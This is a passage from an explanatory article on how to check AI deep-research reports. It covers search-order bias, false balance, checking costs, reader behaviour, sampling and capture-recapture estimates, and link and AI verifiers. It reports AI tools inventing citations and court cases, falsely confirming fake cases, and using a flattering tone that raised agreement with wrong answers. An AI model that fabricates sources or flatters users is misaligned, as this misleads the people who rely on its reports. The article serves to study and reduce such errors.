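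The order of search results also matters. Xiao and Yu let ten models make up to three searches or page visits, and swapped the order of two documents on the first page of results, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, nine models gave that answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. Missing responses made the result for the tenth unclear. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of them. A search engine's ranking could influence which side of a dispute a report takes, especially if the tool stops after a few pages.

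### Settled questions presented as open

A tool can also make the opposite mistake and present a settled matter as a dispute. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite a clear consensus or evidence favouring one side. False balance often comes from the journalistic habit of quoting both sides, which works for opinions but not for facts such as where Barack Obama was born. If researchers applied DeepTRACE's definition to a settled question, a correct answer would count as one-sided for leaving out the false view.

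There is less evidence of false balance than of one-sidedness. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, collected 135,000 responses from three small open models to questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The questions came from simulated users who ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical. None of the models shifted to false balance. When the user doubted climate science, Llama-3.1-8B used language asserting the consensus almost three times as often.

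Llama was less reliable on vaccines, where its rebuttals of myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical. In five-turn conversations about climate change, it corrected myths more firmly under pressure but stated established facts less firmly. A report on a settled question may therefore be sound at first and become less so if the user keeps objecting.

Retrieved pages, which Cheon's tests didn't involve, can introduce fringe views. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes versions of ChatGPT that drew on papers from viXra, an online archive that hosts fringe physics. The chatbots gave fluent, detailed answers about physics, and the researchers saw no reason to think non-specialists would find them unconvincing. The set-up was extreme because the researchers chose the fringe material. A deep-research tool would normally find mainstream pages too, but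 it could still give a fringe paper as much space as the research it disputes.

### What a fair report contains

A tool has to work out what kind of disagreement it is dealing with before it can treat it fairly. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sorted the search results for 458 questions into five categories and defined a suitable response to each.

| Relationship between the sources | Example | Suitable response |
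|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Give a direct answer without adding doubt |
| Different answers that can all be true | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine them and explain when each applies |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally |
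| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Use the most recent figure |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregard the false source |

Only the third category calls for presenting a debate between two sides. Some apparent conflicts disappear when a tool reads the full pages. For example, short search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955 as the year Toyota "first came", but the articles were describing different events in the company's history. Cattan and colleagues found that models often gave the wrong kind of response for the category, and that asking them to consider the type of conflict first helped substantially.

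In a real dispute, a report should give each side space in proportion to its evidence, and equal space only if the evidence is roughly equal. *Super Research* (2026) grades reports on whether their certainty and their distribution of evidence match the state of the debate. The number of retrieved pages is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because many may come from companies with the same interest.

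A fair report also needs to state when and where each position applies. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used models to map expert opinion on high-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Researchers favoured different explanations for different families of materials, and an early consensus had broken up as new discoveries appeared. The overall picture of expert opinion changed little when the prompt or model was changed. This suggests that models can describe a dispute consistently when they have a broad literature to draw on, although they may also reproduce its biases.

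For the heat pump, a fair report could begin with what both sides accept. Suppose they agree that the system costs $6,000 more than a gas furnace after rebates and lasts about 15 years. Ignoring interest and repairs, the time it takes to repay the extra cost is

payback in years = extra cost / yearly saving

A household that saves $600 a year recovers the money in 10 years, but one that saves $300 would need 20 years, which is longer than the equipment lasts. So the dispute is mainly about whether the yearly saving will exceed $400, which depends on future gas and electricity prices. The report should give the best evidence for both high and low price forecasts, date each forecast, and say if it comes from a company that sells heat pumps or gas. If the report favours one forecast, it should explain why and state what price change would reverse the conclusion. The homeowner could then redo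 the calculation with the prices from their own bills.

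## What checking costs and how much readers check

In *The Deep Research problem* (February 2025), technology analyst Benedict Evans traced one number in a deep-research report back to its sources. The report, a sample from OpenAI's product page, covered smartphones, a market Evans knows well. One table put Japan at 69% iOS (iPhones) and 31% Android, citing the websites Statcounter and Statista.

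The tool had chosen two weak sources and misreported both. Statcounter hadn't shown 69% in over a year, and it measures web traffic rather than ownership, which inflates the iPhone's share because iPhone owners use their phones more. Statista republishes other companies' data, in this case figures from the research firm Kantar that were nearly the reverse, at 63% Android and 36% iOS. A Japanese regulator's survey of phones in use found about 53% Android and 47% iOS.

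Evans concluded that he would have to check every other number in the table, and in that case "I might as well do it myself anyway". He didn't expect a somewhat better model to help. If a table goes from 85% right to 91% right, the reader still doesn't know which numbers are wrong.

He also replies to this argument in his essay. If someone asked him for a 20-page report on a subject he knew deeply, he says, the tool could cut the work from a couple of days to a couple of hours, and he could fix the mistakes himself. Both points can be correct, because whether the tool helps depends on how long each check takes and how much harm the missed errors do.

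### How long a full check takes

GPT-5's deep-research reports averaged about 142 statements in the August 2025 audit by Venkit and colleagues. Two other studies give some idea of how long it takes to check one. Graduate students labelling sentences for Hirsch and colleagues took about 10 minutes on each. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), experts spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim.

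Those 400 hours include later rounds in which the experts revisited disputed claims. The first round took 65.5% of the experts' time on the main test set. If the same share applies to the whole project, the first round took about 17 minutes per claim. The one-minute figure in the table is an assumption, included for comparison.

| Basis | Minutes per statement | 142 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a figure on a linked page (assumed) | 1 | 2.4 hours |
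| Hirsch and colleagues | 10 | 24 hours |
| Huang and colleagues, first round (estimated) | 17 | 39 hours |
| Huang and colleagues, all rounds | 25 | 60 hours |

At $35 an hour, the rate Hirsch and colleagues paid, 24 hours of checking would cost about $830. Shorter reports cost less to check. Gemini's deep-research reports averaged 24 statements in the same audit, so checking one would take 4 hours at 10 minutes per statement.

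The measured times are probably too high for ordinary claims. The students working for Hirsch and colleagues had to search several sets of research notes, each with its own citation numbers, choose one of six labels and record the passages they relied on, while most readers only want to know whether a sentence is right. But the students never had to open a web page, so the 10 minutes don't include finding a passage in a long document or getting past a paywall.

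Huang and colleagues set a harder task. They picked claims that were important or likely to be wrong from reports on PhD-level research questions, and had experts judge each one against the wider scientific literature, not just the page it cited. In a pilot, a single difficult claim could take hours to check. By contrast, a homeowner can check a $3,000 rebate by opening the utility's page and searching for the number.

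The units don't quite match either, because Venkit and colleagues split answers into statements, while the other two studies timed whole sentences, which may contain several. Some of the 142 statements are introductory remarks with nothing to check.

A real report mixes statements that are easy to check with ones that are hard. Suppose 100 of the 142 statements take 1 minute each to check, 30 take 5 minutes and 12 take 25 minutes. The full check would then take a little over 9 hours, with more than half of that time spent on the 12 hardest statements.

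Readers can't check some claims, however long they spend. When Venkit and colleagues tried to download the pages the tools had cited, about 15% of the downloads failed because the page was paywalled or unavailable.

### When a flawed draft still saves time

A deep-research tool is worth using for a report if

D > C + R

where D is the time it saves in research and drafting, C is the time spent checking, and R is the expected cost of the errors that remain, converted into hours. R should count only errors beyond those the user would have made without the tool, since people make mistakes too. It also includes the cost of omissions, which no amount of checking individual sentences will reveal.

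If Evans's couple of days means 16 hours and the tool saves all of them, a full check of a report with 142 statements saves time overall only if it averages less than 6.8 minutes per statement, even if no errors remain afterwards. An expert can probably work faster than that. Evans would recognise many of the figures at a glance, and at 1 minute per statement the check would take him 2.4 hours, close to his own estimate. A newcomer who needed 10 minutes per statement would spend 24 hours checking and would have done better to write the report unaided.

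The cost of the remaining errors can be written as

R = n × e × (1 − d) × L

where n is the number of statements, e is the share that are wrong, d is the share of errors that the check catches, and L is the average cost of an error that gets through. If 5% of the 142 statements are wrong, the report contains about seven errors. A check that catches 80% of them leaves 1.4. If each costs two hours to put right later, R is 2.8 hours, and the expert still comes out well ahead. If each costs 100 hours, as a false citation in a court filing easily might, R is 142 hours and the tool isn't worth using without a much better check.

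The same reasoning applies to single statements. Checking one is worthwhile if

e × d × L > c

where e is now the chance that this statement is wrong and c is the cost of checking it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the report overstates the homeowner's rebate by $1,000, and a call to the utility would catch the error 80% of the time. The call is worth $40 on average, which is a good return on five minutes. A sentence about who invented the heat pump may be just as likely to be wrong, but the homeowner loses nothing by leaving it unchecked. So a reader with limited time can skip many statements and still remove most of the risk.

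Evans's argument that better accuracy doesn't help holds only for some uses. If 1% of statements are wrong and errors are independent, a report with 142 statements has a 24% chance of containing no errors. For that chance to reach 90%, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 1,350. If a single mistake would ruin the report, the user has to check everything, whether the model is 85% or 99% accurate. But if each error does a limited amount of harm, going from 85% to 91% accuracy cuts the expected damage by 40%.

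### How many errors specialists catch

The share of errors that a check catches, d, is easy to overestimate. In an experiment published in March 2026, Huang and colleagues tested how well people can check deep-research reports in their own field.

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published as first authors and reviewed papers in subjects such as control theory, public health and education. Each student wrote six research questions, and deep-research systems from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project produced the reports. The students then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking, one from each system. The researchers selected about 40 claims per report for the students to judge.

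About a quarter of the claims each student saw were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made the false ones by altering real sentences from reports, for example by crediting a finding to the wrong paper, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualification. The true ones were narrow claims, such as a single statistic, that the researchers had confirmed in the cited source. The students knew that the material contained hidden tests and their full pay depended on passing them.

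Working without AI help, they judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. They had also reported high confidence in their verdicts.

Of the 143 test claims in the main set, 120 contained planted errors and only 23 were sound, so this result doesn't mean that specialists misjudge 39% of the claims in an ordinary report. The students scored lower than the 84% they would have got by rejecting every claim, which means they accepted many false ones.

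The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many planted errors the students caught. A score of 60.8% is 87 correct verdicts out of 143. If the students judged all 23 sound claims correctly, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, or 53%. If they got every sound claim wrong, which is unlikely, they caught 87, or 73%. So they missed at least a quarter of the planted errors, and probably closer to half.

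A checker with the same skill would score higher on a normal mix of claims. Apart from the planted errors, 27.0% of the claims in the test set were unsupported. If 27 of 100 claims were unsupported, a checker who accepted every sound claim and caught 53% of the others would judge about 87 correctly but still miss about 13 unsupported ones. The researchers deliberately chose risky claims, so the 27.0% isn't an error rate for whole reports.

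The experiment has other limits. The test set covers 15 reports, and each specialist checked three, so the result seems to rest on five people. Planted errors may also be harder or easier to notice than a tool's own errors, although the researchers modelled them on real failures. The students also had no tool to flag suspicious claims. When they later reviewed the evidence collected by AI verifiers, their score rose to 90.9%.

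Most readers of deep-research reports will know less about the subject than these students did. In the pilot, even a small mismatch between a checker's specialty and the report's subject made checking slower and less reliable, for example when a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning checked a report on models that retrieve documents. Checkers were also careful with the first few claims but grew careless later in the session. A reader who checks a long report from start to finish may therefore check the conclusions less carefully than the introduction.

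### How often readers open the sources

These calculations assume that the reader tries to check. In Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 undergraduates used nine AI systems to answer questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn. The researchers asked the students to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but didn't mention the references. They recorded when a student clicked on a reference or held the cursor over one, which often brings up a preview.

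The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so the students previewed about two and opened about one. Both rates were below 25% for all nine systems. The students still gave most systems average satisfaction ratings above 4 out of 5, and often agreed with an answer without looking at any of its sources.

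Suppose a report has 100 citations, and ten of them don't support their sentences. A reader who opened 12% of the links would, on average, open about one of those ten, and would still have to read the page carefully enough to notice the problem.

Twelve students are too few for a reliable estimate, and they had no personal stake in the answers. The systems were ordinary chatbots from July 2025, and someone who pays for a long report may check its sources more carefully. Cursor movements can't show what a student already knew.

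People describe themselves as much more careful. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, and 84.6% said they cross-checked AI answers against other sources. The sample was young, highly educated and recruited largely through social media, so it doesn't represent all users in either country.

The 84.6% and the 12% measure different things. The survey counted anyone who reported checking against an outside source at all, so a person who looked up one answer last month counts the same as someone who checks every sentence. The 12% is a share of links, and a user could open one link in eight, or none, and still truthfully report cross-checking. Respondents who checked typically named only one kind of source, most often Google (64.5%), so few of them may be checking citations at all.

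Users who had complained about wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources were more likely to check (91.5%, compared with 80.8% of the others). The time and money needed for checking may also matter. Users with slow or unreliable internet connections, who wait longer for each extra page and often pay for the mobile data, checked slightly less often (80.7%, compared with 87.2%), though this difference could be due to chance.

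### Who checks, and when

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded people's behavior instead of asking them about it. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. One question was which investment firm had committed $5 billion to a fund for India in 2025. The correct answer was that none had, but the chatbot sometimes named BlackRock. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button to search Google, or use any other site, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

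| Questions for which a participant visited a non-AI page | Participants |
|---|---|
| All six | 82 |
| Between one and five | 54 |
| None | 63 |

Most people either checked the chatbot's answers every time or never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other pages. Whether an answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. People who considered themselves familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it.

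Some participants who visited no outside page questioned the chatbot or consulted another AI tool, and only 13% of all participants did nothing but read the answers. People probably check less than this in ordinary use, because the participants knew that the extension was recording them, earned a small bonus for each question, and had a search button in front of them.

Only 1% of the non-AI pages people visited came from links the chatbot supplied. Users did nearly all their checking through their own searches, which fits the survey's finding that people mainly use Google. Click rates on citations therefore underestimate how much people check. But a separate search tests only whether a claim seems true, not whether the cited page contains it, which matters if the reader plans to reuse the citation.

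The number of non-AI pages people visited also had no detectable relationship with whether they got the answer right, while consulting other AI tools was associated with somewhat higher accuracy. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which sources conflict, which may explain much of this. The chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading one in the search results, so a quick search would often have seemed to confirm it.

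The study also compared two chatbot tones. Half of the participants got a warm version, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and the other half got a neutral version with the same content. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high in the warm group. The warm group didn't check significantly less, so skipped checks don't seem to explain the difference. The study didn't test deep-research reports, which rarely have emojis, but it suggests that presentation can affect how readers judge a claim even when they can check it.

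### Checking by researchers and reviewers

Researchers have professional reasons to check their references, and reviewers read each paper before publication. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about their work as both authors and reviewers and received 94 valid responses.

| Answer | Share | Asked of |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools for research | 87.2% | 86 respondents |
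| Copy formatted references without checking them | 41.5% | 94 respondents |
| Cite papers that an AI suggested without reading them | 17.3% | 75 AI users |
| Don't check references thoroughly as reviewers | 76.7% | 30 reviewers |
| Have never suspected a fake reference as reviewers | 80.0% | 30 reviewers |

In the same survey, 86.7% said they verify references. Since 41.5% also admitted copying them unchecked, some respondents must have meant that they verify only sometimes. Xu and colleagues suspect that people overstated their diligence, which is a reason to treat the 84.6% from Kenya and Nigeria with caution too. The number of reviewers is small, and people who care about the subject may have been more likely to respond.

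About three quarters of the respondents called invented references a major problem or a critical crisis, and roughly the same share thought peer review did little to catch citation errors. Yet 91.5% held authors mainly responsible for accurate citations, and only 3.2% named reviewers. If they came across a suspicious reference, 44.4% would check it privately or ignore it rather than report it.

A paper may have 30 to 50 references, and confirming that a doubtful one doesn't exist takes a long time. Xu and colleagues ran software on 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530 citations that it couldn't match to a known work. Sixteen people then spent about a month checking those by hand, or about an hour per citation if they worked on nothing else. They probably had other duties, and these were the cases the software couldn't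 resolve, so a typical reference would take far less time.

### Errors that reached publication

The hand check confirmed invalid citations in 604 of the papers, or 1.07%. The share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. The rise coincides with the spread of AI writing tools but doesn't prove they caused it, and Xu and colleagues don't know which tools the authors used. Some of the errors certainly predate these tools. Xu and colleagues also checked only titles, so they would have missed citations to real papers that don't support the claims made.

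Sixteen papers cited AugMix, a real paper on image recognition, under the same garbled title. The mistake may have come from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. It could spread without AI because the authors copied the reference and neither they nor the reviewers compared it with the paper itself.

In a better-known case, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte in July 2025. The report, on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, was produced under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist, including a book supposedly by a law professor whose work he knew. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

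Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, and the department published a corrected version in October 2025. That version disclosed the use of a system based on GPT-4o but didn't establish whether it was a deep-research tool, and Deloitte didn't publicly attribute the errors to it. The department maintained that the recommendations were unaffected. The errors still embarrassed Deloitte, and searching for each reference before publication would have cost it much less than the repayment.

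Courts have dealt with many similar cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over a filing that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got a false confirmation. No product called "deep research" existed yet, so the lawyers can't have used one.

In a 2025 California case, *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer used Google Gemini and two AI-assisted legal research products to prepare an outline, then sent it to colleagues at another law firm, who used it in a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing the dispute, wrote that the brief had nearly persuaded him, and that he discovered the problem only when he looked up the cases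 to learn more. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. He didn't specify in his order whether the lawyer used Gemini's deep-research mode or its ordinary chat.

Of these examples, only the error that Evans found on OpenAI's product page definitely came from a deep-research tool. It was a wrong figure for Japan, in a report that OpenAI had chosen as an advertisement for the tool.

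## Checking methods that reduce the risk

Each kind of failure needs its own check, because rereading a report carefully won't reveal a missing supplier or an invented link. Some checks have much better evidence behind them than others.

| Failure | Check | Evidence for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Open the link or run a link checker | Tested, with good results |
| Unsupported or altered claim | Find the passage and compare it with the sentence | People miss many errors alone and fewer with an AI verifier's help |
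| Omission | Run a separate search and measure the overlap | Reviewers have long used it on literature searches |
| One-sidedness | Ask the opposite question and find each side's best source | Reasonable advice |
| Unreliable source | Look up the publisher | Randomised trials, with mixed results |
| Unwarranted confidence | Compare the report's hedges with the source's | Reasonable advice |

### Checking the claims a decision rests on

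A reader with little time should first check the claims that would change a decision if they were wrong. For the homeowner, these include the size of the rebate, the conditions for getting it and the yearly saving.

The benchmark *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) sets a similar order of priority for the people who audit its grading. They always work out the final answer again, then recompute a few figures that must be nearly exact, then check items that depend on a named source. A reader can use much the same order, although nobody has compared it with other orders.

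For each of these claims, the reader should open the source, find the passage and read the sentences around it. Searching the page for a number isn't enough. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only searched the files for the number accepted 87% to 95% of these misplaced numbers. Reports based on web pages may have a different mix of errors, but they can also take a real number out of context. A search for "30%" wouldn't show the homeowner that the survey covered only homes with electric baseboard heaters.

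The reader needs to compare the report with its source on what a number measures, whom it covers, when it was true and how firmly it is stated. Only the last comparison can reveal unwarranted confidence.

If a search doesn't find the passage, the claim is unconfirmed but may still be true. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that certifies a number only when the surrounding text points to the right result. It certified 85 claims, 78 of them correctly, but those 85 were only 23% of all the claims, and human labellers could trace most of the rest. A reader who deletes every claim without a quick match would therefore lose a lot of sound material. It makes more sense to look for a second source, and to drop the claim or mark it as unconfirmed if there isn't one.

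Confirming that a source exists is a much weaker check. According to the University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It*, chemistry students who checked AI-generated citations found that only 58% of the real ones were relevant to their essay topic.

### What a random sample can show

The most important claims may be more or less accurate than the others, so checking them gives little idea of how accurate the rest of the report is. To estimate that, the reader can number the remaining claims and check a sample chosen by a random-number generator. Picking claims by eye tends to favour those that look odd or are easy to look up.

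If a share p of the claims is wrong, the chance that k random checks find no errors is

(1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If 20% of a report's claims are wrong, a random sample of ten will contain no errors about 11% of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>). If a random sample of k claims contains no errors, the same formula gives an upper limit on the report's error rate of about 3/k. At that rate, an error-free sample would occur only about 5% of the time.

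| Clean checks | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean result if 5% are wrong | Chance of a clean result if 20% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% | 11% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | Almost none |

A reader who finds no errors in thirty checks can put the error rate below about 10%, provided that they notice every error. A reader who catches only half of the errors can only put the rate below about 19%. Unaided specialists in the study by Huang and colleagues caught roughly half of the planted errors.

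The number of claims checked matters much more than the share of the report they represent. Gogovi (2026), in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, recommends checking every reference that a chatbot produces from memory, but only a 25% sample of what a tool extracts directly from papers. It's sensible to check less when a tool is more reliable. But a quarter of 20 claims is only five, and if eight of the 20 were wrong, a random sample of five would miss all eight about 5% of the time. A quarter of 400 claims is 100, which is more than most readers need to check. Gogovi doesn't test the 25% recommendation in the paper.

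Checking a sample of a report's statements helps estimate how many are wrong, but it leaves the errors outside the sample uncorrected. Suppose a reader checks 30 of 142 statements and finds three errors. The best estimate is that 10% of the statements are wrong, or about 14, though with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Correcting the three would leave about 11 errors, and the reader would have to check the other statements to find them.

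Sampling also works on excluded material. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) excluded 591 papers from its review, then had a second reader recheck 122 of them. Seven belonged in the review. Because the sample overrepresented small categories, the paper reweighted the result and estimated that 4.5% of the exclusions were mistakes. That implied about 21 more wrongly excluded papers among the 469 that nobody had reread, but the review could restore only the seven it had identified. The estimate also covers only papers that the searches returned, and omissions often happen before that point.

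### Estimating what is missing

A reader needs a separate search to find missing sources, preferably one that works differently from the tool's. The overlap between the two searches also gives an estimate of how many sources both missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

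Suppose a deep-research tool finds 30 relevant sources, a person searching separately finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The tool found 12 of the person's 20, or 60%. If it found the same share of everything, its 30 sources are 60% of the total:

estimated total = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

The two searches found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different sources, so about 12 remain unfound.

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, applied this to a search for clinical trials in the journal *Diabetic Medicine*. They compared a search of Medline, a medical database, with a search through the journal by hand. The estimated total was 160 trials, of which the two searches together had missed about two, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 6. For small numbers they recommend a corrected formula, which adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result. In the example it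 gives

31 × 21 / 13 − 1 = 49

with a 95% interval from 37 to 61. Since the searches have already found 38 sources, anywhere from none to 23 could still be missing. That's a wide range, but it is more useful than a reference list that simply looks complete.

The calculation assumes that finding a source in one search doesn't make it more likely to appear in the other. The searches by Spoor and colleagues came fairly close to meeting this assumption because they missed articles for different reasons. The hand search missed articles through human error, and Medline missed articles with poor index entries or abstracts that didn't describe the study's design. Two AI tools are more likely to miss the same sources.

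Suppose there are 80 relevant sources, but both tools use a search index that contains only 50 of them. One tool finds 30 of these 50, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The estimate is again 50 in total and 12 missing. But 42 are actually missing, because the estimate covers only the index and neither tool could have found the 30 sources outside it. Even within the index, both tools may tend to return the same well-known pages. If this raised the overlap from 12 to 18, the estimated total would fall to 33. The tools would have found 32 sources, and the reader would wrongly conclude that the search was almost complete.

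The method doesn't work at all when one list was built from the other. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes a collection of aviation accident records, reports a plan to estimate missing accidents by comparing the collection with two existing lists. The plan was abandoned because both lists had been used to build the collection, so the overlap would have reflected only the copying. The same problem arises when someone gives a second tool the first tool's report and asks for more sources. The second tool may still find something useful, but the overlap can't be used to estimate how many sources are missing.

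A better second search might use a library database, a trade directory or the reference lists of the best papers. Asking someone in the field is better still when the missing item barely appears on the web. Two web searches would probably have missed the supplier in Thompson's report, and calculating the overlap between their results would not have revealed it.

Human searches are incomplete too. According to *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy*, the main database searches for nine medical reviews found 256 of the 302 included studies, or 85%. The search for one review missed 14 of 51 studies, although the databases contained all 14. *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* found that experts' analyses missed, on average, at least 10% of the studies they should have used. But people and models seem to miss different things. *Evaluating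 human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions about which records to keep, some made by people and others by language models. Seven of the 316 eligible records were each kept in only one set, and in every case people had made that set. The test covered choosing among records, not searching for them, but it suggests that adding a person helps more than running a model again.

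Reviewers also use the overlap to decide when to stop searching. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* estimated that a review of trauma care, which found 40 articles, had missed three (range 0 to 6). Few readers would keep searching for three articles, though many would if the estimate were 12.

### Asking the question both ways

Searching again with the same slanted question won't correct a one-sided report. The homeowner who asked why a heat pump is worth the money should also ask why it is a waste of money. The second question should go into a new conversation so that the first report doesn't influence the answer. The two reports will probably share some facts, such as the purchase price, which are a good starting point. Each will also contain evidence that the other leaves out.

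The homeowner then needs the best source for each side, which may not be in either report. For a heat pump, the best source in favour might be a field study that metered real homes, and the best source against might be an official forecast of rising electricity prices. An installer's sales page and an angry forum post would make both sides look much weaker than they are. If a thorough search finds good evidence on one side and only anecdotes on the other, the question may be close to settled.

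This is reasonable advice, but the evidence for it is indirect. The audit by Venkit and colleagues found that the same tool could argue opposite sides when a question was worded in opposite ways, so asking both questions should bring out more of the dispute. The audit didn't test whether readers who do this reach better conclusions. Xiao and Yu found that asking a tool to look for contrary evidence in a single search helped some models and harmed another.

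Current chatbots catch some false premises easily. In Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), several popular chatbots were asked "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", and all of them correctly answered that the question was based on a falsehood. Across the whole experiment, though, chatbots debunked false stories only about three quarters of the time, so a reader who asks a leading question can't count on being corrected.

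### Looking up the publisher

A cited page can support a claim and still be untrustworthy. Professional fact-checkers address this with lateral reading. They leave an unfamiliar page early and search for what others say about its publisher. Andrews cites the International Life Sciences Institute, which describes itself on its website as a non-profit that uses science to improve health. A few seconds of searching shows that large food companies fund it. Similarly, a homeowner could discover that a neutral-looking ranking of Sacramento installers belongs to the company it ranks first.

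The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Wineburg and colleagues, described in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022). About 500 high school students in one US city took part. Half had six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading and related skills, and the rest had their usual classes. By the end, the students who had the lessons scored twice as high on a test of spotting dubious websites as they had at the start, but they still earned only half the available points. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) also reported that students on an online college nutrition course read laterally more often after their lessons than before.

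A quick reminder helps much less. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) asked UK adults whether science posts on a simulated Facebook page were valid. Some saw a pop-up with tips on lateral reading, and some could double their fee with a correct answer. The table shows the results of the second experiment, which had 3,003 participants and used little-known sources.

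| Condition | Correct answers | Median time on the post |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 64.6% | 33 seconds |
| Pop-up | 66.2% | 34 seconds |
| Payment for accuracy | 71.2% | 48 seconds |
| Pop-up and payment | 72.9% | 58 seconds |

The pop-up made people much more likely to report using the techniques, but the rise of 1.6 percentage points in correct answers could be due to chance. Payment had a clearer effect. Many people apparently need a reason to take the extra time, and readers who are about to spend money because of a report have one. In an earlier experiment by Panizza and colleagues, only 6.7% of those who saw the pop-up used the techniques on posts from generally trusted sources, compared with 20% on posts from unknown ones. Readers may likewise check a report less carefully if it cites well-known names.

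In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, cited by Yazan and colleagues, searching for information about false news also made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate it as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to end up on unreliable pages. Looking up who runs and funds a site is therefore safer than searching for the claim and counting the pages that repeat it.

None of these trials used deep-research reports. In *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, Mah applies lateral reading to AI answers in a one-hour school lesson, but the lesson plan gives advice and reports no results.

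### Automatic link checks

Software can test the web addresses in a report, which is the most tedious part of checking. Rao and colleagues released a free program, urlhealth, that applies their archive test to each address and labels it live, dead, probably invented or unknown. An address is labelled unknown if the request times out or is blocked.

They gave the program to three models, which answered 435 expert questions and could check and replace their own links before finishing.

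| Model | Dead or invented before | Dead or invented after | Unknown after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The true rates afterwards are probably somewhat higher. When the researchers opened 600 of the unknown addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds for each model, the rates rise by one to two percentage points. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses were probably invented, which doesn't match the 0.6%. The two figures may count different sets of links, since the 1.8% is a share of all the addresses the model proposed. Even so, the improvement is large.

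How well this works also depends on the model. The much smaller GPT-5 nano often called the program but then proposed the same bad addresses again. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 7.5% of its links still didn't work.

The link-checking program doesn't test whether a page supports the sentence that cites it. A model may replace a dead link with a live page that fits the claim no better. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, nearly all the links opened, but far fewer of the claims passed the fact check. Someone therefore still has to read the sources after the links pass.

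### AI verifiers

An automated verifier goes further than a link checker by looking for evidence on each claim. Huang and colleagues built one called DeepFact-Eval, which uses the whole report to interpret a sentence, then searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It runs detailed follow-up queries on each document, searches again if there is too little evidence, and gives a verdict with reasons. Because it searches beyond the cited page, it can catch a claim that its source supports but better research contradicts.

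The researchers tested it on 621 claims from deep-research reports, using GPT-4.1 unless otherwise stated. The last column is an estimate based on the published precision and recall and the share of test claims that were unsupported, about 40%.

| Version | Accuracy | Cost per claim | Cost for 142 claims | Unsupported claims it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
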